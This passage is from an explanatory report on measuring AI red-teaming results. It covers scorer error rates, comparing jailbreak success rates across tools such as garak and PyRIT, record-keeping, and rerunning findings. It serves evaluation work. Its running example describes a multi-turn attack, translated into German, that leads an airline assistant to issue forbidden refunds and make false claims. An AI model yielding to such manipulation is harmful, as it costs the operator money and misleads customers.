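The denominator of the formula, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is known as Youden's $J$ and measures how well the scorer separates failures from acceptable replies. When $J$ is zero, the scorer flags both equally often and the formula can't be used. When $J$ is near zero, a small error in the estimate of $q_0$ or $q_1$ greatly changes the corrected rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting $J$ alongside any corrected result.

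The formula can also give a negative failure rate, which is impossible. This happens, for example, when the reported rate is 3% and the specificity is 90%. A negative result may mean that the scorer makes fewer false alarms on the new replies than it did on the labelled ones.

Measuring the scorer's errors on one system and reusing them for another creates a less visible problem. Fiedler studied this with models that answered exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, $J$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In the worse of the case study's two subjects, reusing error rates across models made the more accurate model look less accurate, with apparent confidence. The study used exam answers rather than attacks, but the airline would take the same risk if it measured the scorer's errors on its current assistant and applied them to the replacement.

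The airline also can't use error rates for single replies to correct a success rate for goals, because each extra attempt at a goal is another chance for a false alarm. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent, 15 attempts will produce at least one false success for 26% of the goals where every reply was acceptable. Like rescoring saved conversations, the formula can't undo the effect of a wrong verdict on an adaptive attack.

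### How reliable are model-based scorers?

Recent studies give very different answers, partly because they test scorers on different kinds of replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five of the six used the same judge model, so most of the differences came from the method. JADES was the most accurate. It divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, and it agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies in one set and 95.2% of 330 in the other. Both sets are in English, and each comes from researchers who also proposed one of the six scorers, though JADES did best on both.

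A simpler scorer, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 replies, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Mu's percentages imply about 55 correctly flagged replies, 30 false alarms and 18 misses. The scorer would report a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%, so the overall rate looks reasonable even though many of the individual findings are wrong.

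*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much harsher conclusion. It finds that four scorers did little better than chance at matching human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. However, people labelled only replies that another automated scorer had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that make up much of a normal run and are easy to score. The result is a good guide to how scorers handle difficult cases but probably understates their accuracy over a whole test.

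The scorer that selected replies for human labeling flagged 6,642 as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Taking a vote among several scorers didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

False alarms distort results most when real successes are rare. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with 12 million replies from a small Qwen model. Scoring the same replies under different rules gave success rates of 4.4%, 0.3% and 0.12%. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all the successes that one judge reported were false. These false alarms made up only about 1.4% of the replies, but each prompt had 30,000 replies, so an attack that needed only one success would appear to succeed on every prompt.

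Other scorers mainly err by missing successful attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red teamers labelled 600 attempts by hand. The automated scorer wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a ranking of a model's weaknesses by subject could partly reflect differences in the scorer's accuracy. The labellers weren't experts in these subjects, and their labels may contain errors too.

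For ready-made scanners, the most direct evidence comes from Erez and colleagues, who scored the same garak results with the tool's default scorers and with a language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. In the unstable categories, the default scorers matched another model's reference verdicts 72% of the time, and the language model matched them 89% of the time. One of the researchers checked 200 of the reference verdicts by hand and agreed with 93%. Brokman and Erez both did their research at Fujitsu, so their studies aren't fully independent evidence about garak.

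Scoring can be improved cheaply. Erez and colleagues raised accuracy from 72% to about 82% by replacing only the few worst of garak's scorers with a model, which added $0.15 per scan. Replacing all of them cost $5.25 and gave slightly worse results than replacing 17, because some of garak's simple rules were more accurate than the model.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same kind of thing and each measures it accurately. A rate per attempt and a rate per goal fail the first condition. Rates from testing the model alone and from testing the whole airline assistant also fail it, even if both tests use the same 40 goals.

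The second condition is harder to meet, because using the same scorer doesn't guarantee it. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and a scorer is 80% accurate on both. The scorer can still report failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other if its sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on the first system's replies, but 90% and 70% on the second's.

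Scorers vary this much in practice. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, matched human judgments on 93% of replies from Llama 3.1-8B and 79% from Qwen3-8B. Corrected for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, the scores were 0.83 and 0.12. The researchers also tried two other judges, whose success rates for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B differed by about 30%.

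*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is more optimistic about comparisons. Its scorer misses 16.4% of hazardous replies and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so the paper warns against treating the success rates as precise. It still defends relative grades because the benchmark compares every system with a fixed reference under the same conditions, which should cancel some of the shared error. This is reasonable for errors that affect all systems equally, but it doesn't help if the scorer misclassifies one system's style of refusal more often than another's.

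Comparing rates from different benchmarks is much riskier. If a target's true failure rate were 20%, a scorer with the MLCommons error rates would report 47%, while one with the error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard* would report 17%.

To compare garak with PyRIT, the airline should test the same version of the assistant on the same 40 goals, with the same number of attempts and the same starting database. It should then apply one scorer to all the saved conversations and label a sample from each tool separately, in case the scorer makes different errors on each tool's conversations. If PyRIT still finds more failures, adaptive conversations are a plausible explanation. To confirm this, the airline would also have to give both tools the same budget for model calls.

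### What to record

A second tester can repeat a result only if the first saved enough information. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough. They also found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

For the specialist's false claim about a schedule change, a useful record would contain:

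| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Versions | The assistant and its model, the testing tool, and the attacker and scorer models |
| Settings | Temperature, limits on turns and reply length, and every default in force |
| Prompts | The goal, the assistant's and attacker's instructions, and each message before and after transforms |
| Conversations | Every attempt in full, including refusals and crashes, with the assistant's function calls |
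| Scorer | Its instructions, its threshold and its verdict on each attempt |
| Random seeds | The seed for each run, where the tool or model accepts one |
| Starting state | The copy of the booking database, and the refund records after each attempt |

A *random seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same seed makes it choose the same prompts or transforms. A hosted model may still reply differently. Erez and colleagues recorded their seeds, set the temperature to zero and limited replies to 512 tokens, but still expected some variation from the providers' systems. Providers may also change or withdraw a model without notice, which is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests only open models. After such a change, the saved conversations are the only lasting evidence of what the old model did.

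The interfaces save different parts of this record:

| Interface | What it saves | What the tester should add |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner (garak) | Every prompt and reply, a list of hits and a summary page | The active settings, and the assistant's version and refund records |
| Framework (PyRIT) | Conversations in a database, with messages before and after transforms | The test's own code, package versions and starting database |
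| Graphical interface (CoPyRIT) | Conversations, with labels for the operator and the operation | Settings missing from the screen, and why the tester considered the reply a failure |
| Agentic interface (Dreadnode) | Findings on the platform, with the attack messages and replies | The exact request, the generated script and the version of the agent |

A tool's most convenient report often leaves out the most detail. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) notes that garak's web page doesn't let readers inspect individual failures, although the replies are in a separate file. The version of Giskard that Brokman and colleagues tested in 2024 listed only failed cases in its web report. Testers can check those for false alarms, but they also need the passed cases to find failures the scorer missed.

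In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dreadnode claims that its platform captures every exchange and can export the evidence. If so, it records more than many hand-written scripts do.

### Rerunning a finding in another tool

Suppose the specialist found the schedule-change failure in CoPyRIT and a programmer wants to confirm it in Inspect. The programmer restores the booking database, gives the assistant the same instructions and settings, and sends the specialist's messages in order. The assistant must write new replies, because if the programmer loads the old ones, the test covers only the last step of the conversation.

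A saved conversation may include both the original English message and the German version that PyRIT sent. To repeat the attack in a new tool, the programmer should send either the German text with transforms switched off or the English text with the same translation applied. If the new tool translates the German text again, it will run a different attack.

A single rerun may not be enough to reproduce a failure. The specialist's saved messages produced a forbidden refund in 35% of attempts, so one faithful rerun would miss it 65% of the time. Seven independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of seeing it again. If none of them reproduces the refund, the programmer should first check the settings and the database, then let an adaptive attacker try the same goal.

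Moving the finding to garak takes more work, because an ordinary probe sends one message and this attack needs several. The programmer could write a plugin that holds the whole conversation. They could also fit the story into one message, which might produce a useful test, but the airline should record it as a new attack.

### A scan with no findings

If all 600 conversations end without a reported failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the average failure rate for these attacks is below about 0.5%, assuming the attempts are independent and the scorer is perfect. But each of the 40 goals had only 15 attempts, so the true rate for any one goal could still be as high as 18%. If the scorer catches only 63% of failures, that limit rises to about 29%.

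The zero may also come entirely from the scorer. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that every small standard judge model it tested (7 to 9 billion parameters) undercounted successful jailbreaks. On one set of replies, the reported rate was 0.0%, although larger models and people found substantial compliance. Such a judge could return the same zero every time, so a repeatable result may still be wrong.

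Before accepting a clean result, the testers should test the scorer on known failures in every language they used and read a random sample of the conversations. They should also rule out crashes and other faults in the test. Even then, the result applies only to the goals, attacks and booking states tested.

### Severity labels and compliance standards

Dreadnode's platform automatically grades each finding by severity and links it to security frameworks such as the OWASP Top 10 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This can help the airline sort hundreds of findings and send each to the right team. But such a label classifies a finding without confirming that the problem is real.

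If the assistant invents a booking reference for a passenger who doesn't exist, a model-based scorer could treat the reply as a disclosure, and the platform could then label it "critical" and file it under sensitive information. A search of the booking database would show that the assistant had disclosed nobody's data, though inventing the reference might still be a different kind of fault.

Labels on the test prompts can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on those prompts would be poor evidence that a model breaks the policy, even if the scorer recognised answers accurately.

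To validate a serious finding, the airline should reproduce it from a fresh database, check the booking or refund records, and ask someone who knows the fare rules whether the outcome was forbidden. It can then rate its severity by the money or personal data at risk and how easily a passenger could repeat the attack. The misdirected refund might get a low automatic score because every message was polite, yet it would cost the airline money each time it happened.
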